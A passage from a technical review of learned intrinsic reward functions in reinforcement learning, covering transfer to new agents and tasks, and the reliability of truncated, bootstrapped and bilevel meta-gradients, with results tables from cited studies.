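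The history and the long horizon thus do separate jobs, and later work on a different kind of agent points the same way. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* tested transformers that remember earlier episodes directly, so the memory is in the policy and there is no learned reward. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is perfect play, the agents scored:

| Change | Three-armed bandit | Grid world |
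|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Memory cut from 1,024 to 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| A new task after every episode, on average | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| No credit for later episodes | no appreciable loss | 0.408 |

In the bandit, a further cut to 32 tokens lowered the score to −0.052. Memory was again essential, as was a task that lasts long enough for information to be useful. Agents still explored without credit for later episodes, but in the grid world the score fell by more than a third. The proposed explanation for the bandit result is that an agent with little experience of a task makes variable choices, which become more consistent as evidence accumulates. The agent therefore collects information without valuing it. The effect resembles Thompson sampling, a standard strategy that picks each option with the probability that it is the best.

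An agent may explore because its reward function favours unvisited cells, or merely because it varies its choices while it is unsure, so the word "curiosity" needs care. Random ABC gives clearer evidence of deliberate exploration than Empty Rooms does. Going to an object with an average value of 0 rather than one that averages 0.25 makes sense only if the agent can use the information later. The learned reward encouraged this choice, but it was worse when trained on the episodic return.

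### Beyond four small worlds

Zheng and colleagues call their experiments proofs of concept. They designed each world to contain one regularity that held without exception, then trained the reward function on thousands of lifetimes in that world. The results show that a reward function can capture such a regularity. They can't show how often realistic families of tasks contain anything comparable, or whether training would find a weaker pattern among many irrelevant ones.

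No later study appears to have repeated the explore-then-exploit experiments on a larger benchmark with a reward trained by meta-gradient over many lifetimes. Two studies come close, but each trained the reward in another way.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used MiniGrid, a standard collection of grid worlds with keys, doors and a restricted view. Each reward combined four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Twelve numbers set how much reward each event gives and how soon it can be rewarded again. An evolutionary search scored each candidate by training new agents on two tasks, for about 2 million steps each, and averaging their success rate over all of training. This resembles a lifetime objective because it counts the early failures. Metoyer published the plan for the final tests before the search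 began.

The best reward found this way was then tested on 20 new agents per task, including a task that the search had not used. The average success rates over training were:

| Reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Plus novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Plus searched reward | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
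| Plus hand-designed reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The searched reward function rewards the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening of a door or box in every episode. As in Key-Box, it encourages the intermediate steps of a task that a new agent would rarely complete by chance, and it did much better than a novelty bonus on all three tasks. This is evidence that the Key-Box result doesn't depend on one specially built environment. On KeyCorridor, however, the hand-designed reward function did better still. There it still rewarded exploring, but otherwise rewarded only picking up the key and opening the door that was locked at the start. Metoyer suggests that the searched reward function gives its single door reward for whichever door the agent opens first, but did not test this.

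The searched reward also resets at the start of every episode, so it can encode what is true of all the tasks, such as the usefulness of keys, but not what the agent has learned in its current lifetime. Nothing in the study therefore corresponds to trying A and C and then settling on one. The study does illustrate how much a searched reward depends on what the training worlds contain. When Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with an extra action that triggered the intrinsic reward without any progress on the task, the success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136. No world used in the search had offered that action, so the search could not reject rewards that agents could exploit with it.

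*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* moved from grids to a simulated robot arm in the MetaWorld benchmark. Its reward function had a memory that lasted for the whole lifetime, as in the 2020 study. In each lifetime, a new agent had to reach a target, close a door or press a button. The agent could observe the positions of the objects involved but not the goal position. The reward network was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards as its actions, which avoided differentiating through the agent's updates. During this training, the outer loop scored progress with MetaWorld's detailed hand-made rewards. The reward network received only a signal for success or failure, which was also the only extrinsic reward available in the tests.

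In a lifetime of 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, agents that learned directly from the success signal made little or no progress. Agents with the learned reward succeeded much more often and also outperformed agents that learned from the detailed hand-made rewards. They did as well with new positions of the target, door or button as with those used in training. However, the researchers trained only three separate reward functions per benchmark, and they chose tasks on which the hand-made rewards led to at least some progress.

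They also tried a broader benchmark, with ten kinds of task for training and five others for testing. The learned reward still helped new agents on the test tasks, but their success rates were considerably lower than on the training tasks. The study doesn't examine what the reward encouraged from one episode to the next, so the results don't show whether the robot arm first searched for the target and then returned to it, as the agents did in Empty Rooms.

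## Does a learned reward help agents and tasks it was not trained on?

The new agents in the grid-world experiments resembled the training agents in almost every way. They had the same network design, the same four moves and the same learning algorithm, and their tasks came from the same distribution. Only their starting weights and the details of each task, such as the goal's position, were new. A reward function that works under these conditions might still fail after a larger change. There are four changes to consider, with different evidence for each:

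- a new random initialisation, which is part of every lifetime experiment;
- a new set of actions, which Zheng and colleagues tried in Random ABC, the small room with three objects of uncertain value;
- a new learning algorithm, which they tried in the same room;
- a new kind of task, for which the most direct evidence comes from a simulated robot arm.

### New starting weights

A reward function that has trained one agent well can fail to train a new one, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They studied rewards learned from preferences. In this method, a labeller compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a network learns to assign more reward to the preferred clips, and the agent trains on the network's output. The researchers then froze the network, trained new agents on it from random weights, and scored those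 agents by the true reward, which they had used to generate the preferences.

McKinney and colleagues varied the first agent's practice from 1 million to 8 million steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. More practice made the first agent better but the new agents worse. The researchers suspect that a practised agent produces mostly clips of good running, so the network learns little about a beginner's clumsy movements.

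LIRPG, which trains one reward function alongside one agent, runs a similar risk. The lifetime method largely avoids this risk because its training includes thousands of agents that start untrained, and its outer loop scores the reward by how much it helps them.

The length of training can matter as well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected flawed reward functions with feedback and then trained new agents on them. The new agents behaved near-optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, though, performance deteriorated when they trained for far more steps than were used while correcting the reward. A reward function with a memory could have the same problem in a lifetime longer than any used to train it. The grid-world experiments don't test this, because each environment has a fixed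 number of episodes per lifetime.

### Two rivals that carry over a policy

Zheng and colleagues also compared their method with MAML and RL², which carry over a policy instead of a reward. MAML (*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, 2017) carries over starting parameters that adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) carries over a recurrent network whose memory lasts for the whole lifetime.

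RL² is a strong competing method. Duan and colleagues tested it on slot machines with unknown payout rates, against methods designed specifically for this problem. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, RL² earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classic method. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² earned less than the Gittins index, averaging 438.9 compared with 463.7.

In the grid worlds, RL² did better overall than the learned reward. MAML and RL² performed well from the start of a lifetime because their policies already contained the skills of moving around a room and reaching objects. An agent with the learned reward started with random behaviour and had to learn those skills, but it overtook MAML and ended at about the same level as RL². It may have overtaken MAML because MAML's knowledge is all in the initial policy, while the learned reward guides the agent for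 its whole lifetime.

Zheng and colleagues note that their method is, in a sense, a special case of RL². In both, a slow outer loop trains a set of weights, while something else changes quickly during the lifetime. In RL², this is the network's memory, and the trained weights alone determine how it changes. In the reward method, it includes the policy parameters $\theta$, which follow an ordinary policy gradient instead of a learned update rule. Fixing the update rule gives up some flexibility, but it separates the reward function from the agent, so a designer can replace the agent and keep the reward.

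### New controls

Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC with two new sets of actions. One swapped left with right and up with down, and the other added four diagonal moves to the original four. The learned reward function still gave new agents useful rewards in both tests. MAML and RL² did poorly with the swapped controls because their policies were strongly biased towards the old ones. For example, an agent that had learned to choose "left" to reach an object would now move away from it.

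Swapping the left and right controls is an easier test of a learned reward than it looks. A new agent's policy network has four outputs with random weights, and nothing distinguishes the output for left from the output for right until learning begins. Swapping the labels therefore produces another random agent, as likely as the first. If the reward depends only on where the agent goes, agents with normal and swapped controls have the same chance of following any given path through their lifetimes, so the reward function does not have to adapt.

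MAML and RL², by contrast, had trained with only one set of controls. A more even comparison would shuffle the controls between lifetimes while training RL². RL² receives its last action and the resulting state as inputs, so it could in principle work out what each action does. Zheng and colleagues did not run this comparison.

The diagonal moves are a harder test of the reward function, because they produce changes of position that never occurred in training. But they are weaker evidence that policies cannot transfer. Zheng and colleagues write that a policy from MAML or RL² cannot be applied to the larger action set, but a designer could add four outputs that the old policy never uses. The policy would then play as well as before, since the original moves still work.

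### Does the reward depend on actions?

Zheng and colleagues say the result occurs because their reward function rewards changes of state rather than actions. But their formal definition makes the reward a function of the whole history, including every action the agent has taken. In a deterministic room, an action and the move it produces carry almost the same information, so training does little to determine which one a network relies on. A network that had learned to reward action 1 because it moves the agent right, towards object A, would still reward that action after the swap, when it moves the agent left.

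A network with one input for each of the four original actions would have no input for a diagonal move. Since the second test could still be run, the network in these experiments seems not to have taken actions as input. LIRPG's reward network does, and in its Atari tests Zheng and colleagues found the expected correlation between an action's average intrinsic reward and how often the policy chose it. Such a reward would probably mislead an agent with rearranged controls.

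Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already analysed this problem for rewards inferred from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the inferred reward is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, but the network expresses it in terms of states and actions:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

$T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. In the original environment, the bonus does not change the best policy, because its terms cancel along any path. If the environment changes so that $a$ leads to a different state, the bonus still uses the old one, so the terms no longer cancel and the best policy can change.

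Fu and colleagues proved that a reward that depends only on the state avoids this. Suppose the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets a mild condition. Then an inferred reward that leads to the best policy in one environment will still do so no matter how the effects of actions change. They also state the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. That seems too strong for rewards that take the actual next state as an input. A bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ depends on both states, yet it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, as Ng and colleagues had shown. A reward for changes of state can therefore still work under new dynamics, but it isn't guaranteed to.

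Their experiments changed the environment more drastically than swapped moves do. In a small maze, they moved the walls so that the expert's path was blocked. Only the state-only reward from their method consistently led new agents to the target. In another test, they inferred a reward from a four-legged robot that ran normally, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Average scores over five runs were:

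| What carried over to the disabled robot | Score |
|---|---|
| A policy that imitated the expert | −58.8 |
| The state-only reward | 130.3 |
| The true reward, for comparison | 315.5 |

With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn towards its goal and crawl on its two good legs. This supports the idea that a reward can remain useful after a change in dynamics makes the old policy fail, though the robot scored less than half of what it did with the true reward. The learned reward also came from demonstrations of a single task and contained no information about how to explore from one episode to the next.

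### A new learning algorithm

Zheng and colleagues trained their reward function on actor-critic agents, which combine a policy gradient with a value function. Once trained, the reward also helped Q-learning agents in Random ABC. This is notable because the optimal reward depends on the agent that learns from it.

However, both kinds of agent start with no knowledge, choose actions from the current state alone, and change their behaviour through repeated small updates. A reward that makes up for these limits in one can plausibly do so in the other. An agent that remembered earlier episodes or planned ahead would be a harder test. In the corridors with the hidden worm, for example, a novelty bonus was valuable because the agent had no memory of where it had looked.

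*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a formula for updating the reward that applies to any reinforcement learning agent. The derivation starts from a chain rule like LIRPG's, but replaces the agent's learning algorithm with a simplified one that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. A designer can use the formula to train a suitable reward for each algorithm, which is different from transferring one finished reward between algorithms.

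### "What" to do and "how" to do it

According to Zheng and colleagues, a reward captures what an agent should strive to do, while a policy captures how it should behave. If the goal stays the same, the reward remains valid for an agent with different controls or a different way of learning, but the policy may not.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't follow from the mere fact that something is a reward. Fu and colleagues showed that if their method may use any function of state and action, its ideal reward is

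$$f^*(s,a) = \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the expert would take that action. An agent that trains on this reward learns to copy the expert, so the reward stores "how" in full. In the maze, such rewards encouraged new agents to take the expert's old route, into the wall. Whether a reward transfers depends on what it responds to.

The rewards learned in the grid worlds also contain more than goals. In Non-stationary ABC, the penalty for visiting the best available object shortly before a swap helps only agents that are slow to abandon a firm habit, and it would hurt an agent that could change its behavior immediately. The penalty depends on how a particular kind of agent learns, so it might not help a different kind. The transfer tests used only Random ABC, where the reward mostly has to convey which object to visit.

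The paper's abstract claims that learned rewards generalise to "changes in the dynamics of the environment". This is technically correct, since the dynamics include the effects of actions, but the tests changed only those effects. They all used the same 25-cell room, with the same objects and goal.

### A reward network trained like an agent

The robot-arm study, *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, changed the task instead of the agent. Its reward network, which learns by ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards as its actions, is an LSTM that outputs a normal distribution. During training, the algorithm draws each reward at random from that distribution. If better extrinsic results than expected follow a reward, the outer loop makes that reward more probable in similar circumstances. In its simplest form, this is the ordinary policy gradient again:

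$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\eta \log \pi^{r}_\eta\big(r^{\text{in}}_t \mid \tau_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^r_\eta$ is the reward network's distribution over possible rewards, $\tau_t$ is the history so far, and $A_t$ measures how much better than expected the later results were. The study used PPO, which also limits the size of each update. In tests, the network outputs the mean of its distribution instead of a random sample.

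The formula contains no derivative of the agent's policy update. The outer loop treats that update as one more unpredictable part of the environment, which is why the method is called "black box". The researchers acknowledge that a meta-gradient can give a less noisy signal, because it accounts for how the reward changes the policy, but their method can use any learning algorithm in the inner loop.

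That freedom matters here because the agent takes so many gradient steps. It learns from only 4,000 steps of experience, in two policy updates, but each update passes 64 times over a batch of 2,000 steps, split into 16 portions, which makes 1,024 gradient steps. Differentiating through all of them would take a lot of computation, and stopping after five, as Zheng and colleagues do, would cover almost none of them.

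The researchers also discounted later results by episode, with a factor of 0.9, instead of by step, so later episodes still counted even when earlier ones were long. They credited an intrinsic reward only with what happened after the policy update that used it, because the reward could not have affected anything earlier.

The arm's policy receives 39 numbers that describe its surroundings, with zeros in place of the hidden goal position, and outputs four numbers that control the arm. For each of the three single-task benchmarks (reaching, door closing and button pressing), the researchers drew 50 variations for training and another 50 for testing. They trained ten new agents on every test variation, or 500 for each reward function. The only extrinsic rewards were between 0.3 and 1 for the first success in an episode, with more for a quicker success, and −0.2 at the end of a failed episode.

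The learned reward's success with new positions is good evidence that such a reward can transfer to variations of a familiar task with continuous movement, a setting very different from a grid world. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because the policy doesn't change during the first four episodes, so the agent has little opportunity to search systematically across many episodes.

On the broader benchmark, ML10, agents did considerably worse on new kinds of task than on the ten training tasks, even though some of the new tasks closely resemble the training ones. For example, agents trained on tasks that included opening a door and closing a drawer were tested on closing a door and opening a drawer, among other tasks.

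The researchers tested whether it would be better to learn something other than a reward. An ordinary agent judges an action by adding up the rewards that follow it. In a variant of their method, the network output a score for each action directly, as a learned advantage function, and the agent no longer needed a value function. This variant did slightly better than the learned reward on reaching, button pressing and ML10, but the difference was statistically significant only for button pressing and ML10's training tasks. Both methods did much worse on the unfamiliar tasks than in training, so learning a reward had no particular benefit there.

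The study did not test new controls or new learning algorithms, and its reward network may be poorly suited to them. The network's inputs include each action and the probability the policy gave that action. It could therefore give the wrong rewards if the controls were rearranged, and a Q-learning agent has no comparable probabilities.

### New kinds of task

Policies have trouble with unfamiliar tasks too. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy-based agent on the same family of benchmarks. The agent was near-perfect on six single-task benchmarks and matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on a set of 45 training tasks, but it failed on the five manipulation tasks held back for testing. Raising the number of training tasks from 10 to 45 is therefore not guaranteed to solve this problem. In all 50 environments, the agent did adapt to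 an unfamiliar reward for simply reaching a given position.

The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes the effectiveness of meta-learned components, including intrinsic rewards, as unknown outside the tasks they were trained for, and adds that they can sometimes do harm.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows how such harm could arise. In a simple grid world, a network learned to predict a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. Its predictions were accurate in that world, but they relied on something that merely accompanied success. If the world also contained an object that destroyed the goal, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object without the agent earning any actual reward.

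Rewards learned by other methods have transferred across somewhat larger differences in agent and task. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) learned a reward from videos without any record of the robot's actions. With no further training of the reward, new agents learned from it to close a door and a window at least about as well as they did from a reward trained on those tasks. Closing was already familiar from training, though, and only the object was new in the window task. The reward also rose at the right moments in videos of a different robot, for example when that robot took an umbrella out of a stand.

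*FORM* (2025) expresses its rewards as logical rules about properties such as colour rather than about individual objects. After learning a task with two yellow checkpoints, agents learned versions with more yellow checkpoints faster. But they reused their old policies as well as the rules, so the faster learning can't be attributed to the reward alone.

The widest transfer came from a reward that carried over no trained weights. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for short programs that compute a curiosity bonus. A program may contain neural networks, but these start from random weights in every lifetime and adapt to whatever inputs and actions the new environment has. The search tried about 26,000 programs in a grid world and scored each by how many different cells its agent visited. The researchers then took the 16 best programs to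 two simulated robots, with no images and with continuous movements. They mixed each bonus with the task's reward by a formula that they had found on a third task, landing a spacecraft. The formula shifts the weight from curiosity to the task as the lifetime goes on. Average rewards per episode, with a margin of one standard deviation, were:

| Source of the bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
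| Programs from the grid world | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published human designs | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

Although the search used only one simple world, the programs it found clearly beat the trivial bonuses and roughly matched the human designs. They could transfer to such different tasks because they contain a general method for finding new experiences and no facts about any particular place. The reward function in Random ABC, by contrast, encodes the fact that object B is never worth visiting, which saves every new agent in that room a wasted trip but is useless to a robot learning to hop.

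## How reliable is the meta-gradient, and what else can train a reward?

Alet and colleagues found their curiosity programs by testing thousands of candidates, without using a gradient. The grid-world rewards were learned with a meta-gradient that reaches back through only five policy updates, although a lifetime can contain up to 31,250. Such a gradient can point in the wrong direction if it covers too few updates or is too noisy, and covering more updates takes more memory.

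### Five updates or fifty

Truncation does the most harm when a reward takes a while to pay off. Suppose an agent can either take a token worth 0.2 or try to open a box worth 1. An intrinsic bonus for trying the box determines the share $x$ of episodes in which the agent does so. Its chance of success starts at zero and grows with practice, reaching $0.02\,x\,k$ after $k$ policy updates. The average extrinsic return per episode, and its derivative with respect to $x$, are then

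$$R(x,k) = 0.2\,(1-x) + 0.02\,k\,x^2, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = -0.2 + 0.04\,k\,x$$

Suppose the current bonus makes the agent try the box half the time. After 5 updates, it succeeds in 5% of its attempts and averages 0.125, less than the 0.2 it would get from tokens alone. After 50 updates, it succeeds in 50% and averages 0.35. The derivative is −0.1 at 5 updates and +0.8 at 50, so a meta-gradient based on the fifth policy lowers the bonus, and one based on the fiftieth raises it.

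Later in the lifetime, once the agent succeeds more than 10% of the time, five-update windows would favour the bonus. But if the early windows have already removed the bonus, no agent practises enough to reach that success rate. The lifetime value function can prevent this because it adds an estimate of the reward after the window. However, it first has to learn that practice leads to more reward later, which requires lifetimes in which agents practised.

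### The reward also changes the agent's experience

A larger reward for visiting object A has two effects. Each visit to A changes the policy more, and the agent then visits A more often, so its later updates use different experience. Differentiating through the updates captures only the first effect, because it holds the experience fixed. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, write the full gradient for a lifetime of $K$ updates as

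$$\nabla_\eta J = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbb{E}\Big[ G_k \Big( \nabla_{\theta_k} \log p(e_k \mid \theta_k)\, \nabla_\eta \theta_k + \sum_{j<k} \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p(D_j \mid \theta_j)\, \nabla_\eta \theta_j \Big) \Big]$$

Here $G_k$ is the return of an episode $e_k$ played with policy $k$, and $D_j$ is the batch of experience that policy $j$ collected for its update. The sum over $j$ is the sampling correction. It credits earlier experience with later returns, so it is especially important for exploration.

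Most meta-gradient methods, including LIRPG, omit the correction, and Vuorio and colleagues knew of no truncated method that used it. However, Zheng and colleagues' lifetime method seems to include it within each window, because it credits every action with the extrinsic rewards from all later batches, including those that later policies collected.

The omission can be serious. In one experiment, Vuorio and colleagues trained agents on slot machines and used meta-gradients to learn two step sizes, one for early training and one for late training. The uncorrected gradient moved the step sizes away from a local optimum, while the corrected one converged to it. DiCE, a technique for computing second derivatives, also moved them away from the optimum. It estimates the derivative of the average policy gradient, but an agent updates on a sample. Differentiating the sampled update directly, as Zheng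 and colleagues do, avoids this error.

The correction makes the meta-gradient much noisier. The full unbiased gradient had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than an uncorrected gradient through one update, partly because the uncorrected gradient was about ten times too small. The correction sums a term for every action in a batch, so larger inner batches make it noisier, even though more data usually reduces noise.

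Vuorio and colleagues then moved to a grid world where two objects swapped values every 6,400 steps. A small network, trained by meta-gradient, set how strongly the agent should favour varied actions. Window length mattered most. The correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. The researchers concluded that no method they tried was good enough to train complex learned components. That may be too pessimistic, since Zheng and colleagues did train a recurrent reward network, though the network needed a lot of training to master very small worlds.

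### Longer windows are noisier

Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, measured the effect of the window's length in the game Snake. Their agents learned four settings by meta-gradient, including the discount factor. To compare windows fairly, the researchers computed several updates ahead, used them for the meta-gradient, and then kept only the first. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

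| Updates in the window | Final return | Standard deviation of the meta-gradient, relative to one update |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 3, mixed | 115 | 1.7 |
| 5, mixed | 113 | 2.6 |

The ranking is uncertain because there were only three runs and the returns with one update varied widely, but the growth in noise is much clearer. In a simpler prediction problem, the researchers averaged 256 meta-gradients at every step to remove most of the noise, and the longer windows learned faster. So a longer window gives a better direction on average.

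Averaging takes many samples, however, because the standard deviation of an average falls only with the square root of their number. Based on the figures for Snake, a five-update gradient needs about 74 samples to be as steady as a single one-update gradient, and a ten-update gradient needs about 550. The grid-world experiments use 64 parallel lifetimes, which is close to 74, although the noise there may differ.

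The mixed versions in the table are a remedy that takes less computation. They combine the gradients from all windows up to the maximum length and give shorter windows more weight. With a maximum of three updates, the weights are 47%, 32% and 21% for windows of one, two and three updates. This mix kept the higher return of the three-update window and cut the standard deviation to just over a third.

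### Beginners and experienced agents

The reward function also changes while an agent trains on it. In Key-Box, a full-length lifetime spans 6,250 outer updates, so the reward function may differ greatly between the start and end of an agent's training. A new agent that trains on the finished function uses the same one throughout. If the parallel lifetimes are all at a similar stage, many updates in a row from experienced agents could also erase what the function had learned about helping beginners. The reward network's record of the lifetime should help, since it allows the network to reward beginners and experienced agents differently.

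Luketina and colleagues also tested such a record with a Q-learning agent that entered a new, randomly generated grid world every 100,000 steps. Meta-gradients adjusted how often the agent explored. With 1,000 possible worlds, a fixed exploration rate gave a total return of 12.03, and a single rate adjusted by meta-gradient gave 11.71. A network that set the rate from recent rewards gave 13.36, and one that also received value estimates and prediction errors gave 13.63.

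Even this network needed time to learn. In the world with two objects, no version of the meta-gradient beat a fixed setting when the objects swapped values every 25,000 steps.

### Aiming at a later version of the agent

Bootstrapped meta-gradients look further ahead without differentiating through more updates. Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, developed them for learned training settings. Applied to a reward function, the method would work like this:

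1. Update the policy $K$ times with the current reward function, and keep the information needed to differentiate through these updates. The result is $\theta_K$.
2. Update it another $L-1$ times without keeping that information, then take one gradient step on the designer's own objective. The result is the target, $\tilde\theta$.
3. Treat the target as fixed, and change $\eta$ so that the first $K$ updates would have brought the policy closer to it:

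$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \beta\, \nabla_\eta\, D\big(\tilde\theta,\; \theta_K(\eta)\big)$$

The distance $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ. In the example with the token and the box, the target might be the agent after 50 updates, which opens the box in half its attempts. To get closer to this target in only five updates, the agent needs more practice, so the outer loop would raise the bonus instead of lowering it.

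Without the last step of the target, the outer loop would train the reward function to lead agents faster to wherever it already leads them, regardless of extrinsic reward. Flennerhag and colleagues found that a target made only with the learned rule could derail training. They also proved that an outer update improves the policy if the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough and the target is suitable, but the proof does not account for sampling noise, which is a problem in reinforcement learning.

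One experiment compared ordinary and bootstrapped meta-gradients over 50 runs in a grid world where two objects swapped values. A longer window did not clearly improve the ordinary meta-gradient. A bootstrapped meta-gradient that differentiated through one update and used a target seven updates further ahead did better than an ordinary one that differentiated through eight.

Adding bootstrapping to STACX, an agent that already learned its training settings by meta-gradient, raised its median score on 57 Atari games from about 350% of human performance to about 610%. About 30% of the improvement came from looking further ahead, 45% from rescaling the gradient step that produced the target, and 25% from the choice of distance. Bootstrapping therefore helps largely for reasons unrelated to truncation. The same is true outside reinforcement learning. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context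 Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) trained networks to represent signals such as images, and a bootstrapped target improved results even when training and testing used the same number of updates.

In Luketina and colleagues' two-object experiments, the target raised a policy-gradient agent's return by 2% when the meta-gradient adjusted a single number, and by 10% when the meta-gradient trained a network with access to recent rewards. None of these experiments trained a reward function, so we don't know how large the benefit would be for one.

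### Storing fewer intermediate results

Differentiating through a policy update means differentiating a gradient. Standard software does this by working backwards twice, so it must store the intermediate results of the first calculation. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, avoid much of this storage by rearranging the calculation.

Suppose the policy update is $\theta' = \theta + \alpha g(\theta, \eta)$, and $v$ is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to $\theta'$. Its derivative with respect to the old parameters is

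$$v^\top \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \theta} = v^\top + \alpha\, v^\top H$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the inner objective. It is symmetric, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so $v^\top H$ has the same entries as $Hv$. This second product is the rate at which the policy gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v, \eta) - g(\theta, \eta)}{\epsilon}$$

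A program can compute this rate forwards, alongside the gradient, and discard each intermediate result after using it. A similar exchange works for the derivatives with respect to $\eta$. The method never builds $H$, and the answer is exactly the same as before.

Kemaev and colleagues tested this on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters and two, four or eight inner updates. They also saved the inner gradients instead of recomputing them. With both changes, the memory for intermediate results fell by about 75% in 80% of the configurations, and by more than 90% in the best cases. Computation sped up by a median of 12%.

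Even with these savings, memory limits the length of the window, because the computer must still store the model's parameters and the optimiser's internal numbers for each update. At four bytes per number, the 306-million-parameter model needs about 3.7 GB per update, or 29 GB for eight updates. A lifetime of 2,500 updates would require over 9 TB. The saving also grows with the number of layers, so the small policy networks in the grid worlds would gain less. The gradient itself is unchanged, so over a longer window it would be just as noisy as it was without the savings.

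### The gradient at the end of learning

Bilevel reinforcement learning avoids differentiating through individual updates by asking a different question. It assumes that the agent trains on a reward until it finds the best policy $\theta^*(\eta)$, and then asks how a change in $\eta$ would change that policy. When the solution is well behaved, calculus gives the answer:

$$\nabla_\eta \theta^* = -\big[\nabla^2_\theta J^{\text{in}}\big]^{-1} \nabla_\eta \nabla_\theta J^{\text{in}}$$

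$J^{\text{in}}$ is the inner objective. The formula doesn't depend on how the agent reached the solution, so there is no window to choose. But for a policy with 100,000 parameters, the matrix to invert has 10 billion entries.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid this matrix by adding an entropy term to the agent's objective. The best policy then has a known form, the Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are exponentially more probable. With a temperature $\kappa$ that controls how much the policy varies its actions, its derivative is simple:

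$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\kappa} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_\eta \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\nabla_\eta Q(s,a) - \nabla_\eta V(s)}{\kappa}$$

The algorithm can estimate $\nabla_\eta Q$ and $\nabla_\eta V$ much as an agent learns ordinary values, using the gradient of the reward in place of the reward.

The main result is that reaching an accuracy $\epsilon$ takes $\tilde O(\epsilon^{-2})$ samples, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The best earlier result for continuous states and actions was $\tilde O(\epsilon^{-3})$. Making the error ten times smaller would take about 100 times as many samples, compared with about 1,000 times as many for the earlier method.

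The proof assumes bounded rewards, further regularity conditions, and a policy network that can closely approximate the Boltzmann policy in both its log-probabilities and their derivatives with respect to $\eta$. Any remaining mismatch between the two policies leaves an error in the gradient that more samples don't remove. Saxena and colleagues don't assume, as earlier work did, that the inner problem has a single best solution or that the outer objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which every point with zero gradient is a global optimum.

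This theory doesn't validate the five-update gradient, and it leaves out learning speed, which is much of the reason for a lifetime objective. The potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, for example, leave the best policy unchanged. If the outer objective depends only on that policy, its gradient with respect to such a bonus is zero, even if the bonus would save a new agent thousands of episodes. The bilevel approach suits problems where only the final policy matters. One of its main applications is learning a reward from human preferences.

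### Searching without a meta-gradient

Evolution strategies need no derivative of the policy update at all. They add random changes to the reward parameters, train agents on each changed version, and move the parameters towards the versions that scored well:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[\varepsilon\, F(\eta + \sigma \varepsilon)\big]$$

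Here $\varepsilon$ is the random change, $\sigma$ sets its size, and $F$ is the score. If $F$ is the return of a complete lifetime, there is no truncation, but the number of samples needed grows with the number of parameters. Evolution strategies had a lower variance than the full corrected meta-gradient in the slot-machine experiment of Vuorio and colleagues. In the grid world, evolution strategies learned quickly but then lost the good solution.

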